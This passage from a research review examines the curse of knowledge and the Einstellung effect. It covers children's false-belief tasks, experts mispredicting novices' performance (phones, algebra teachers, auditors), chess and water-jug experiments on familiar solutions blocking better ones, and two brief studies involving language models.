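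This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea that people can't set aside what they know, since both groups of children had just learned something they would have had to ignore. It fits the fluency explanation well, but it also fits the idea that people judge by cues. An unfamiliar answer is a sign that few other children know it, so a child who takes that into account is reasoning sensibly.

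To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to make something feel easier without teaching people anything new. *A 'curse of knowledge' in the absence of knowledge* (Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 359 undergraduates, in which a misread feeling of ease was enough to make students overestimate how common a piece of knowledge was. The experiments show that this feeling can cause the bias, but not that it always does, because people who know an answer may also have trouble setting it aside.

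In the doctoral thesis *The nature, development and implications of the 'curse of knowledge' in childhood*, Ghrear (2021) argues that misattributed fluency is necessary as well as sufficient for the bias. If so, the bias should disappear whenever knowledge does not feel easy. The findings on unfamiliar answers support this for children and trivia, though a few experiments can't establish it for every kind of knowledge. Supporters of the fluency explanation also cite the violin task, because only knowledge that made sense in the story seemed to cause a bias. That argument is weaker now that the estimated effect of plausibility has fallen from 0.65 to 0.24.

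### Children who know where the ball is

Researchers also disagree about what causes the errors in the children's version of the violin story. In the standard test, Sally puts a ball in one place and leaves, and another character moves it. Most three-year-olds, who know where the ball is, say that Sally will look in the new place. Many psychologists conclude that children of that age don't yet understand false beliefs. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed*, suspected that knowing where the ball was interfered with the children's answers.

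They acted out four such stories with stick figures and four coloured boxes for 230 children aged three to six. In two stories the children learned which box the object had gone into, and in the other two they learned only that someone had moved it. Three-year-olds had an estimated 26% chance of answering correctly when they knew the new location, about the same as guessing. When they didn't know it, their chance was 58%, about the same as that of the older children, who did about equally well either way.

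The result shows that knowing the location misleads young children, but not why. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon had obtained a similar result in 2016 with children aged two and a half. They thought the children couldn't suppress the urge to point to where the object really was. Fluency could also explain it, if the true location came to mind more easily.

Children could also pass the easier version without understanding anything about Sally's beliefs. A child who doesn't know where the ball is now might point to the original box only because it is the one box the story clearly connects with the ball. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues sensibly left out stories in which a child had forgotten the original box, so every answer in the analysis came from a child who had the information needed for this shortcut.

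Other results are less consistent. Call and Tomasello found in 1999 that a test which withheld the object's location was as hard as the standard one, even for four-year-olds, though their procedure was quite different. Ghrear's thesis includes two experiments on the question, with conflicting results. In one, younger children did better when they had less knowledge to ignore. In the other, the children's knowledge biased their answers, but reducing the bias did not help them. The thesis also reports the curse of knowledge among children of the Turkana, a nomadic herding people, which makes the bias less likely to be a product of Western schooling.

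### Warnings and instructions

Warning people about the bias generally doesn't reduce it. A warning might help if people overestimated what others know because they didn't try hard enough to set their own knowledge aside. But Tullis and Feder cite a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell in which explicit warnings failed to reduce the bias, and a 2020 study by Damen and colleagues in which telling readers to focus on another person's perspective, either before or during the task, also failed to reduce it.

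Tullis and Feder came close to warning their students about the curse of knowledge. They told them to estimate what people who hadn't studied the answers would know, and that they might see the same questions more than once. The students still overestimated what others would know. In the first of their violin experiments, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt gave participants a short exercise meant to make them think about either themselves or other people. The exercise made no difference, but the experiment found no curse of knowledge to begin with, so it can't show whether such exercises would reduce it.

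The loss of cues may explain why general instructions help so little. A student who is warned that her estimates are probably too high still doesn't know which ones are, or by how much. Even if she lowered them all by the right amount, she would still misjudge which questions are harder. Taking another person's perspective has a similar limit. Someone who can't remember which parts of a subject were difficult has to guess what beginners find difficult, and may guess wrong.

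Information about the other people is more promising. Tullis and Feder cite studies from 1985 and 1993 in which people made better estimates when they received useful clues about what a particular person had experienced. They suggest short tests during a course as one source of such clues for teachers. In the third experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, the students who stopped paying for harmful information had also seen how others actually performed. Such data can improve estimates without making anyone better at imagining what a beginner thinks.

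In Tullis and Feder's fourth experiment, students who estimated what others knew before answering the questions themselves overestimated somewhat less on questions they had studied two or three times. But their estimates were less accurate on questions they had never studied, so the benefit of estimating first depends on how much the person already knows.

These laboratory students also had an advantage over experts, because they had learned the answers minutes earlier and could easily remember that other people had not. Tullis and Feder expect that estimates would be more biased after students had had time to forget where their knowledge came from, but they did not test this. An engineer who learned to read circuit diagrams twenty years ago may no longer remember finding them confusing, and may not know which parts of her knowledge are unusual.

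## Working experts predicting how beginners will do

Working experts might make larger prediction errors than the trivia students, because they have had far longer to forget what starting their subject was like. But some experts, such as teachers, watch beginners fail every day, which might reduce their errors.

### How long beginners take to learn a phone

In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked experts, people of intermediate skill and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. According to the blog of OpenSesame, an online-course marketplace, the task was learning to use a mobile phone, including saving and erasing voicemail messages. In 1999 many people had never done this. People with more expertise made worse predictions, underestimating how long beginners would take.

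Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. The *Conversable Economist* blog (2021) reports that experienced salespeople predicted beginners would take about twice as long as they really did. That would mean the salespeople underestimated beginners, the opposite of the curse of knowledge. The blog relied on another blogger's summary, and someone along the way probably inverted the ratio.

Experts and novices differ in more than skill. People who sell phones for a living, for example, may always have been quick with gadgets and may assume that everyone else is too. In a second study, Hinds therefore controlled how much expertise the participants acquired. Those who acquired more again made worse predictions, which is good evidence that the expertise itself caused the error. But an experimenter can't give participants ten years of experience, so the study is better evidence about early learning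 than about the effects of a long career.

Hinds concludes cautiously that people of intermediate skill "may be more accurate" than experts. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) state her finding more firmly in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, where they say that experts make larger errors than intermediates. They also give her explanation that experts fail to recall the difficult period before they mastered the task. Intermediates have been through that period recently.

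Complete beginners also predict badly, at least when they predict their own progress. Billeter and colleagues had 48 people trace stars while looking only at a mirror image of their hands, in four rounds of five minutes, and paid them partly for accurate predictions. After reading the instructions, people overestimated their first-round score by 2.7 stars on average. After two minutes of practice, they underestimated it by 1.2. The curve fitted to their scores rises from 6 stars in the first round to about 17 in the fourth, but after practising, people predicted 8 stars less improvement than they achieved. Their predictions became accurate only just before the last round. Beginners who have started practising may therefore underestimate how fast people learn, while experts overestimate it. This would explain why people with intermediate experience might predict best, though Billeter and colleagues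 did not ask anyone to predict other people's progress.

OpenSesame describes two ways that Hinds tried to correct the experts' predictions, neither of which worked. In one, experts thought back to how they had learned the skill, and in the other, they read a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Thinking back may not have helped because experts had forgotten their early difficulties. The list's failure is more surprising, since it would have supplied what they had forgotten. Perhaps it named the difficulties without showing how many minutes each one adds. OpenSesame also reports that experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did, which suggests that they knew what beginners had to do but misjudged how hard each step would be.

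### Which algebra problems students find hard

Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, tested whether teachers know which problems are hard for students, which is a matter of resolution rather than calibration. Mathematics teachers and education researchers ranked arithmetic and algebra problems by how hard they expected students to find them. Nathan and Koedinger compared these rankings with algebra students' results.

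The rankings were wrong in a consistent way. Teachers tended to believe that students master equations before they learn to solve word problems. For example, one problem might be the equation 4x + 10 = 34, and another might ask for the price of a ticket when a customer pays $34 for four tickets and a $10 programme. A mathematician sees the story as the equation plus the extra work of translating it. But a student can solve the story by taking 10 from 34 and dividing by 4, without writing any algebra, whereas she can't solve the equation until she can read the notation. In the students' results, skill with word problems tended to come before skill with symbols.

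In Nathan and Koedinger (2000), *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers ranked problems. The high school teachers were the most likely to think that symbols come first, and they made the poorest predictions of how students would do. The evidence for this pattern comes from several samples. Nathan (2004) counts three groups of teachers (67, 105 and 48 people) and two groups of students (76 and 171).

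It is less clear that the teachers' own expertise misled them. Their rankings closely matched the order implied by common textbooks, so they may simply have learned a wrong theory from the books they taught with. Nathan and Petrosino tried to separate the two explanations in 2003 by studying 48 trainee secondary teachers. Trainees with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to see equations as a prerequisite for story problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach. Nathan and Petrosino called this the "expert blind spot". Their result weakens the idea that years of teaching from textbooks caused the error, but it doesn't rule out the textbook explanation, because people who study more mathematics also read more mathematics textbooks.

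Nathan argued that teachers will change such beliefs only if training addresses them openly, and designed an activity to do this for five high school teachers who volunteered. Five volunteers are too few to show how teachers in general would respond.

### Trainee and experienced teachers

If watching pupils corrects the curse of knowledge, experienced teachers should predict better than trainees who know the same mathematics. *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers* (Hellmann and Nückles, 2013) compared 34 trainees with 13 teachers who had worked for about 13 years on average. Under time pressure, each person solved ten problems of the kind 14-year-olds meet at school. After each problem, they estimated how many pupils in an imaginary mixed-ability class of 30 would solve it. Hellmann and Nückles also gave the problems to 54 real pupils.

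Half of the problems were in an ordinary format, and the other half were designed to help beginners, for example by printing the angle sizes next to the diagram instead of scattering them over the sheet.

| | Ordinary format | Format designed for beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who solved the problem | 44% | 51% |
| Trainees' average error | +16 points | +7 points |
| Experienced teachers' average error | +6 points | −1 point |

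The two groups of adults solved about equally many problems themselves, between 74% and 79%, so a difference in mathematical knowledge does not explain why the experienced teachers predicted better. Classroom experience is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Although the trainees' errors were clearly different from zero and the teachers' were not, the difference between the groups was not significant. With 13 teachers, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The size of both groups' errors also depends on whether the 54 pupils were as able as the imaginary class.

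Although their averages don't show it, the experienced teachers also largely missed the benefit of the better format. It helped the pupils by 7 points, but the teachers expected about half the class to succeed with either version. The trainees expected the better version to be slightly harder.

Hellmann and Nückles attribute this to the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders people who already know what to do. The trainees did find the beginners' format harder to work with. Larrick and Feiler describe the same reversal among doctors diagnosing skin diseases. Trainee doctors were more accurate if they read a list of the visible signs before seeing the photograph, while family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list. An expert who judges teaching material by how well it suits her will therefore sometimes choose the wrong version for beginners.

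Hellmann and Nückles found that in both groups, the adults' estimates of the pupils' success followed how hard the adults themselves found the problems more closely than how well the pupils did. This fits the idea that people start from their own experience. However, some of the link may come from the procedure, because the adults rated their own difficulty only moments before each estimate, and the comparison used just five problems of each type per person.

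### Knowing which mistakes students make

Research on science teachers suggests that knowing which mistakes beginners will make matters for learning. In 2013, Philip Sadler and colleagues reported on 181 American middle school teachers of physical science and 9,556 of their students. Students and teachers answered the same multiple-choice questions, and the teachers also picked the wrong answer they expected students to choose most often. On questions where a very popular wrong answer reflected a common misconception, classes gained much more over the year if the teacher could identify the misconception than if the teacher knew only the right answer. On questions without a common misconception, it was enough for the teacher to know the subject.

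Sadler and colleagues did not assign teachers to know or not know the misconceptions, so the link between teachers' knowledge and students' gains may arise because better teachers also know more about their students. The question-by-question pattern suggests this is not the full explanation, because teachers who were better in every way should have had larger gains on all kinds of question. The knowledge that teachers lacked was also fairly specific. Knowing that students find forces hard is much less useful than knowing which wrong belief about forces most of the class holds.

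### Auditors who had to justify themselves

Professionals outside schools seldom have to predict how beginners will do, but they often have to set aside something they know. For example, an auditor who knows that a company has failed may have to judge what its accounts suggested beforehand. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, asked whether auditors would do better if they had to justify their judgements to others. Accountability makes people think harder, so it should help if the bias comes from too little effort.

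Experiments published in 1995 tested auditors and MBA students on two auditing jobs, assessing whether a company could stay in business and checking whether its figures looked plausible (analytical review). Both groups showed the curse, and making them accountable did not reduce it. In a third experiment, participants had to explain why a particular outcome might not have happened, and the curse disappeared.

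This is one of the few remedies that has worked. It differs usefully from Hinds's list of beginners' problems because it made people produce their own reasons against what they knew, instead of reading someone else's. Whether it would help a phone expert is unknown. Kennedy defined the curse broadly, as failing to disregard information one has already processed, and her auditors were not estimating how long a trainee would take to do anything.

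Her results also appear to conflict with the Australian experiment by Reeve and colleagues, in which relevant audit experience did reduce the effect. The two are compatible if experience helps only when it is relevant to the task. An auditor who has evaluated hundreds of control systems may have a firm view of what the evidence supports before hearing the outcome. General auditing experience does not necessarily give an auditor such a view.

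### Overrating one's ability to explain

Experts can also misjudge how well they can explain their own subject. Fisher and Keil's *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), which shares its main title with Hinds's paper, examines this problem rather than predictions about beginners. In their experiments, people with expertise were more confident that they could explain things, but were surprised at how little they understood after writing out a full explanation. Better-educated people judged their understanding accurately on merely familiar topics, but lost this advantage on topics related to their college major. Fisher and Keil traced the error to people remembering that they had once understood the subject without noticing how much detail they had forgotten.

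A college major provides modest expertise, and a graduate who last opened the textbook years ago knows the subject differently from an engineer who uses it every week. So the finding applies best to people who studied a subject once and are still treated as the authority on it. They could overestimate what a beginner knows and then be unable to explain what the beginner is missing when asked.

People who make charts can have a related problem, because a pattern that is obvious to them may be invisible to others. Cindy Xiong, Lisanne van Weelden and Steven Franconeri told people one of several stories about political events and then showed them a graph of polling data. Each story made a different feature of the graph stand out. People then predicted what viewers who had not heard the story would notice, and they tended to choose the feature from their own story, even though they were told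 to ignore the story. The participants were not professional designers, and their only expertise came from a brief story they had just read. The study therefore belongs with the trivia experiments, although it is often cited as evidence about people who design charts. It shows that the curse affects what people expect others to see as well as what they expect them to know.

### Language models

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested a way around experts' difficulty in putting their own skill into words. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o examples of how novice and expert mathematics tutors had replied to children's mistakes, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2, and had it write out the steps behind the experts' replies. Then 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote their own replies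 to such mistakes, using the model's guidance, a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with expert tutors, or no guidance. The model's guidance narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the interview-based guide did. The model needed the examples of real tutoring to achieve this, and it did better when free to choose the number of steps, so part of its advantage may come from the format. The study scored the quality of the replies and did not measure children's learning.

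*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports the bias in the models themselves. Models wrote lines for fictional characters who could not have heard or understood a fact in the model's input. For instance, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, replies used the fact 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when the character did not know the language, and 72 points more often when the character could not hear. Five of six proprietary models rarely did this, though changing the layout of the input raised the rate in two of the six. The resemblance to the human bias is only partial, because most of the models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could hear and understand,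 a question that a person under the curse gets wrong. Removing the fact from the input stopped the problem, but telling the model about the character's limits often did not.

### Years of expertise and feedback from beginners

Hinds's studies are the best evidence that the error grows with expertise. The other results do not support a simple rule that more years mean a larger error. Hellmann and Nückles's experienced teachers overestimated pupils' performance by 6 points at most, compared with about 12 points for the students in Tullis and Feder's first experiment after three rounds of trivia. Trivia and geometry are too different for a close comparison, but if long expertise always made the error much larger, we would not expect the teachers to predict better than students who had just learned the answers. No study has measured the error in the same people, or on the same task, after both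 ten minutes and ten years of experience.

The studies fit better with the view that skill increases the error in predicting how beginners will do, and that seeing beginners' results can reduce it. Phone salespeople may never find out how long a customer spent on voicemail at home, but mathematics teachers see test results every week, and their average estimates seem to improve. This fits Larrick and Feiler's view that expertise depends on feedback. They treat teaching as a form of expertise separate from skill in the subject.

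But the results for teachers also show that contact with beginners is not enough. High school teachers spend their days with algebra students, yet they ranked the problems least accurately. A teacher can learn from a test that a pupil failed a story problem, but not that the same pupil would have failed the matching equation too, unless she sets both. A textbook that always teaches equations first gives her little reason to do that. The experienced teachers in the German study could likewise learn from exams that about half of a class will solve a typical problem, but not how much a better diagram would have helped, since they would normally see only one version of the problem.

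Useful feedback would therefore let experts compare how the same beginners do on two versions of a task, or compare the results with predictions they wrote down beforehand. A proper test would give this feedback to a randomly chosen group of experts, then ask all the experts to predict how new beginners will do on new tasks. Without such a test, the evidence for feedback comes from the 13 experienced teachers and Sadler's correlations. Experts probably improve by learning from beginners, but this has not been established.

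## Chess and puzzle experiments on familiar solutions that block better ones

Expertise may also harm experts' own work, because a solution they know well comes to mind first and keeps them from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set or attitude. To demonstrate it, researchers must show that people who miss the better solution could find it if the familiar one were not there, which they can do with puzzles and chess positions.

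### Luchins's water jugs

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment in 1942. He asked people to work out how to measure an exact amount of water using three jugs of known sizes. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice, which leaves 100. Luchins gave people several problems with this solution, so they soon learned to apply it without much thought.

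He then gave them jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3 units. More than 80% of participants missed the shortcut. This is hardly a serious mistake. As Shulman (1951) pointed out in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, someone who has practised the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and might lose time by looking for a shorter one.

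The next problem was a better test because the practised method no longer worked. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the old method gives 42, while the shortcut gives 28 − 3 = 25. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64% of the practised group failed to solve this kind of problem, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice problems.

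Luchins found that people under time pressure stuck to the long method even more. Giving people real jugs and liquid did little to weaken the habit. He also reported anecdotally that extra practice made no difference. Crooks and McNeil later tested this with between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose.

The jug experiments show only that recent success with one method can hide an easy alternative, because solving a few jug problems does not make anyone an expert. The control group did better without any special skill, which fits the claim that fresh eyes help. But an expert's habits come from years of training, which also teaches many alternatives.

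### Two chessboards that differ by one bishop

In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins's design for chess. Twelve players solved four problems using the "smothered mate", in which a player sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto its own king's escape square, then checkmates with a knight. Good players learn this sequence early. Saariluoma then showed them a position that allowed the smothered mate but also two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 missed both. After practising problems that used one of the shorter wins, players found that one but still missed the other.

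In another of Saariluoma's experiments, six players looked at positions that had both a familiar solution and a better one. They chose the best solution 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. Six other players of similar strength saw almost the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the best solution 69% of the time. But Saariluoma had asked the players to find checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from reconsidering, and only three of them had a rating above 2100. He also did not check whether the players who missed the better solution could find it once the familiar one was gone.

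Bilalić and colleagues ran a stronger version. Their "two-solution" board allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Both begin with the same queen check. The familiar mate continues with a knight check, and the shorter one with a queen move that gives no check but threatens mate on two squares. On the "one-solution" board, one black bishop stood elsewhere and guarded the square the knight needed, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move mate intact.

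Thirty-four strong players looked for the shortest win on the two-solution board, thinking aloud and with no time limit. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the one-solution board. Another 24 players, of average to good club strength, saw only the one-solution board. The table gives each group's strength in standard deviations above the average rated player, using a mean rating of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200.

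| Group | Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move mate on the two-solution board | Found it on the one-solution board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 5.5 | 100% | (already found) |
| International Masters | 6 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | 1 | – | 13% |
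| Class C | 8 | 0 | – | 0% |

Every expert who missed the shorter mate on the two-solution board found it on the other board, so they all had the knowledge to find it. Six Grand Masters are too few to show that Grand Masters never miss it. By fitting a curve to the results of all 34 players, Bilalić and colleagues estimated that a typical Grand Master has a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate, compared with 32% for an International Master, 12% for a Master and 1% for a Candidate Master.

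All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. The Grand Masters found the three-move mate after a median of 7 seconds. The players who missed it gave up after 8 or 9 seconds, so the Grand Masters did not succeed by searching longer.

The short searches leave another explanation open. On the one-solution board, Masters took 44 seconds on average to find the mate, and Candidate Masters took two minutes. On the two-solution board, players who missed the shorter mate had stopped after about eight seconds. Perhaps they would have found it if they had kept looking, but saw little reason to because a five-move checkmate wins just as surely as a three-move one. In that case, the familiar solution made them stop too early but did not make them unable to see the alternative.

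### How a familiar move costs three standard deviations

To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues compared experts on the two-solution board with weaker players on the one-solution board, looking for how much weaker a player had to be to do equally badly without the distraction. For example, 18% of Masters found the shorter mate when the smothered mate was also possible, compared with 13% of Class B players, who are three standard deviations weaker, when it was not. The researchers then repeated the comparison with new experts and four other positions.

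| Experts on two-solution boards, and weaker players on one-solution boards | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters (with Grand Masters in the second experiment) and Class A | 50% and 63% | 92% and 91% |
| Masters and Class B | 18% and 13% | 69% and 66% |
| Candidate Masters and Class C | 0% and 0% | 35% and 47% |

Each pair is about three standard deviations apart, or roughly 600 rating points. A player almost never loses to someone that much weaker.

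The first experiment alone would be weak support for this figure. It used one position, and 13% of Class B players means one person out of eight. The match between Candidate Masters and Class C players is also weak evidence, because both groups scored zero and any weaker group would have too.

The second experiment is better evidence because its task was closer to what players do in a real game. Thirty-six new experts had up to five minutes to find the best move in each position. The familiar move usually gave them a clear advantage, and the best move gave them a bigger one. Again, every expert who missed the best move found it once the familiar one was unavailable. The experts' results closely matched those of weaker players, but the researchers had chosen positions that contained a trap, so "three standard deviations" describes how much a familiar solution can lower experts' performance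 in such a position. It does not mean that Masters play like average club players whenever a familiar idea comes to mind.

The effect also depends on how hard the better move is for the player to find. In a fifth, easier position, all 36 experts found the best move even though the familiar one was available. Fewer than half of the Class C players found it, although all of them did when the familiar move was unavailable.

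### Where the players were looking

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an eye-tracking experiment that tested whether players miss the shorter mate only because they stop searching too early. If so, they should look around the board while they search. One group of Candidate Masters saw the two-solution board and another saw the one-solution board. Nobody in the first group found the three-move mate, and everyone in the second group did.

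The researchers compared how long players looked at squares that mattered only for the smothered mate with how long they looked at squares that mattered only for the shorter mate. Players who saw the two-solution board said they were searching for a shorter win, but their eyes stayed mostly on the smothered-mate squares throughout. Players who saw the one-solution board divided their attention about equally at first, then concentrated on the shorter-mate squares shortly before they announced the answer. Bilalić and McLeod report that when the first group learned that the same shorter mate had been available all along, one player replied, "No, it is impossible".

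According to Bilalić and colleagues, familiar solutions block better ones through a loop. A player recognises a pattern and remembers how to use it. That memory directs attention to the pieces involved, and what the player sees there confirms that the pattern fits. Other pieces get little attention, so nothing interrupts the loop, and the player sincerely believes the search is open-minded.

The eye movements show that the players were searching in the wrong place even before they stopped, so early stopping is a less complete explanation of their failure. They don't prove that attention caused the failure, because people look at what they are thinking about. A player who can't stop thinking about the smothered mate will look at its squares whatever the reason. The experiment was also small, with only five players on the two-solution board. Bilalić and McLeod write that people under the effect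 are "literally blind" to some details, but the evidence shows only that the players spent little time on the crucial squares, not that they couldn't see them.

The familiar solution also continued to distract players after it was no longer possible. Experts who had first tried the two-solution board took 78 seconds on average to find the mate on the one-solution board, even though they were already familiar with the position. Equally strong experts who had not seen the earlier board took 37 seconds.

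### When the familiar move is a blunder

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, asked what happens when the familiar move is bad. They tracked the eye movements of 17 expert players and 17 "novices", who were unrated but active club players. In each of four positions, one corner of the board seemed to offer a well-known checkmate, but an enemy piece prevented it. The best move was elsewhere on the board.

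In one position, the familiar move was still fairly good even though it didn't lead to mate. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose it. These 16 players kept looking at that corner throughout. The other nine experts found the best move. They gradually looked away from the corner, apart from short glances back, apparently to plan how the best move would affect the pieces there.

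In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened the player's position. No expert chose it, and most club players avoided it too. Both groups gradually turned their attention to the rest of the board. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder provides feedback. Players have a reason to search for another move when they see that the familiar one fails, but not when it works well enough.

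This explanation is sensible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because only one position had a fairly good familiar move, and everyone saw it before the three blunder positions. Other differences between the positions, or the practice players gained, could account for part of the result.

It also seems to conflict with the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues. In one of their positions, the familiar move lost the game by force, yet Candidate Masters did worse on that position than on any other. A bad familiar move probably helps only if the player can see that it is bad. Some players in Sheridan and Reingold's study misjudged the familiar move even where it was fairly good. Two of the eight experts who chose it, and four of the eight club players, had not ruled out that it led to checkmate.

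### What other experts expected

Bilalić and colleagues also showed 12 other experts, whose average rating was 2231, the two-solution position and both solutions, and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the three-move mate. The experts predicted 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One of them remarked that "No Master would miss" it. The experts also overestimated the results of the second experiment, predicting 97%, 89% and 73% when the actual figures were 92%, 69% and 35%.

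The 12 experts ranked the groups correctly but underestimated the gaps between them. This resembles the curse of knowledge, but as in Newton's tapping study, no comparison group made estimates without knowing the answer. The experts may simply not have known how strongly a smothered mate distracts other players.

### Does expertise make people rigid?

Some theories of skill predict that experts will become rigid, because automatic procedures are hard to interrupt. Others predict that experts will become more flexible, because chess players learn to distinguish similar-looking patterns as they improve, so they should notice sooner when a standard solution does not fit.

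Some of the evidence that expertise makes people rigid comes from a 1989 study of bridge players by Frensch and Sternberg. Experts and novices played against a computer under altered rules. Experts had more trouble than novices adapting to changes in the game's deep structure, while novices had more trouble with changes to its appearance. But the experts still outperformed the novices in the altered game, which limits how far the study supports the value of novices.

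In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) found that students who knew more about baseball did worse on some word puzzles. In each puzzle, 24 undergraduates saw three words, one after another, and had to find a fourth that formed a phrase with each. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". Baseball fans tend to think of "home plate", and "home" also fits "broken", but it doesn't fit "shot". Students who knew a lot about baseball solved 15% of these misleading puzzles, while those who knew little solved 40%. Both groups solved 50% of the puzzles unrelated to baseball.

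Wiley found the same pattern in a second experiment with 40 people. Some of them tried the puzzles again after spending about ten minutes on other tasks. This break helped people who knew little about baseball but not those who knew a lot. Wiley suggests that the unwanted idea fades for most people during a break, but a fan's knowledge brings it back as soon as the puzzle reappears. If so, taking a break would be poor advice for experts who are stuck.

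Wiley's "high-knowledge" students needed to answer only 15 of 45 baseball questions correctly, so few were likely to be experts. She also designed the misleading puzzles to exploit baseball knowledge, which might help with other puzzles. But it didn't help these students even when "home" was the right answer (38% against 40%). Wiley warned that she had not tested creative problem-solving within an expert's own domain.

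*Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) opens with a review of other cases in which people with less expertise did better. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a new tax rule they had just read, which disallowed some standard deductions. Waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. Doctors diagnose patients more accurately than trainees do, but remember less of the exact information they were given. Expert programmers are worse than novices at recognising programs they have already analysed.

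The memory findings may be the most useful to someone looking for a role for novices. Experts seem to store the meaning of what they see and discard the details, so a less experienced colleague might remember a detail that later turns out to matter. But that colleague might not recognize that the detail matters, and these studies did not test whether the novices' memories improved anyone's decisions.

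Bilalić and colleagues reply that most of this evidence comes from outside the experts' domain. Bridge with new rules is a different game, bartenders are experts in serving drinks, not in geometry, and baseball knowledge is irrelevant to word puzzles. They also note that a more controlled repeat of the water-level study found instead that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

Their reply is convincing for the word puzzles and the water-level task, but less so for the accountants, whom they do not discuss. Adapting to new tax rules is part of an accountant's job. In many professions, the danger comes just after the rules change, before the expert has adapted. Calling the changed task "a different domain" may protect the claim that experts are flexible, but clients can still get the wrong tax advice.

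Their stronger argument comes from chess, where the best players were the least affected. In three of the four harder positions in their second experiment, some players saw the best move immediately. Players in the strongest group who missed it at first still found it later in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise, not less, is the cure for inflexibility.

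The best players may simply have known the rarer solution well and had nothing to overcome, so Bilalić and colleagues tried to reduce differences in knowledge in a third experiment with 12 specialists in one line of play. In the first position, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as the specialists knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, while the other seven players all failed. Most of the players mentioned the right plan but dismissed it as bad, and the best players then went back and examined it more closely.

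Even this experiment can't separate flexibility from knowledge, because Grand Masters are also better at judging whether a plan is good. None of the chess studies follow the same person over time, so they can't rule out that people who become Grand Masters were unusually flexible from the start. If they were, more training would not make every Candidate Master equally flexible.

Evidence from other fields is limited. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which expert bush firefighters made opposite predictions about how the same kind of fire would spread, depending on the context the researchers gave. One senior expert was not misled, which resembles the chess results, but this is only one person.

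Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, takes a position between the two sides. He uses the term "cognitive entrenchment" for a high level of stability in the mental structures people use to understand their domain. He argues that entrenchment depends on task environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise, so experts can avoid the inflexibility that may come with it. His argument is theoretical, but it fits the chess results better than a simple rule that experts become more rigid as they learn. People who cite "entrenchment" as a reason to distrust experts leave out his point that experts can remain flexible.

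### Weaker players on the same board

The three-standard-deviation figure compares Masters with weaker players who had an easier board, on which nothing distracted them from the better move, so it does not show that average players would have done as well as Masters on the same board. When Bilalić and colleagues gave the original two-solution board to players weaker than Candidate Masters, all of them missed the three-move mate. On the harder positions of the second experiment, several weaker players found some of the best moves, but far less often than the Candidate Masters did. In Sheridan and Reingold's study, equal numbers of experts and club players chose the familiar move in the one position where it was fairly good, but the experts chose better moves overall.

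The chess experiments are therefore good evidence that a familiar solution can hide a better one from experts, but not that novices would see it. Finding the three-move mate takes a good deal of chess knowledge. Only one of the eight Class B players found it, even when the smothered mate was not possible.

A second expert of the same strength would not have helped much either. All 11 Candidate Masters in the first experiment gave the same wrong answer, and so did the five in the eye-tracking experiment. They had not influenced one another, but they had all learned the smothered mate and all saw it first. This is a shared error, a mistake that several judges make in the same direction because they rely on the same frame, so asking more Candidate Masters would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

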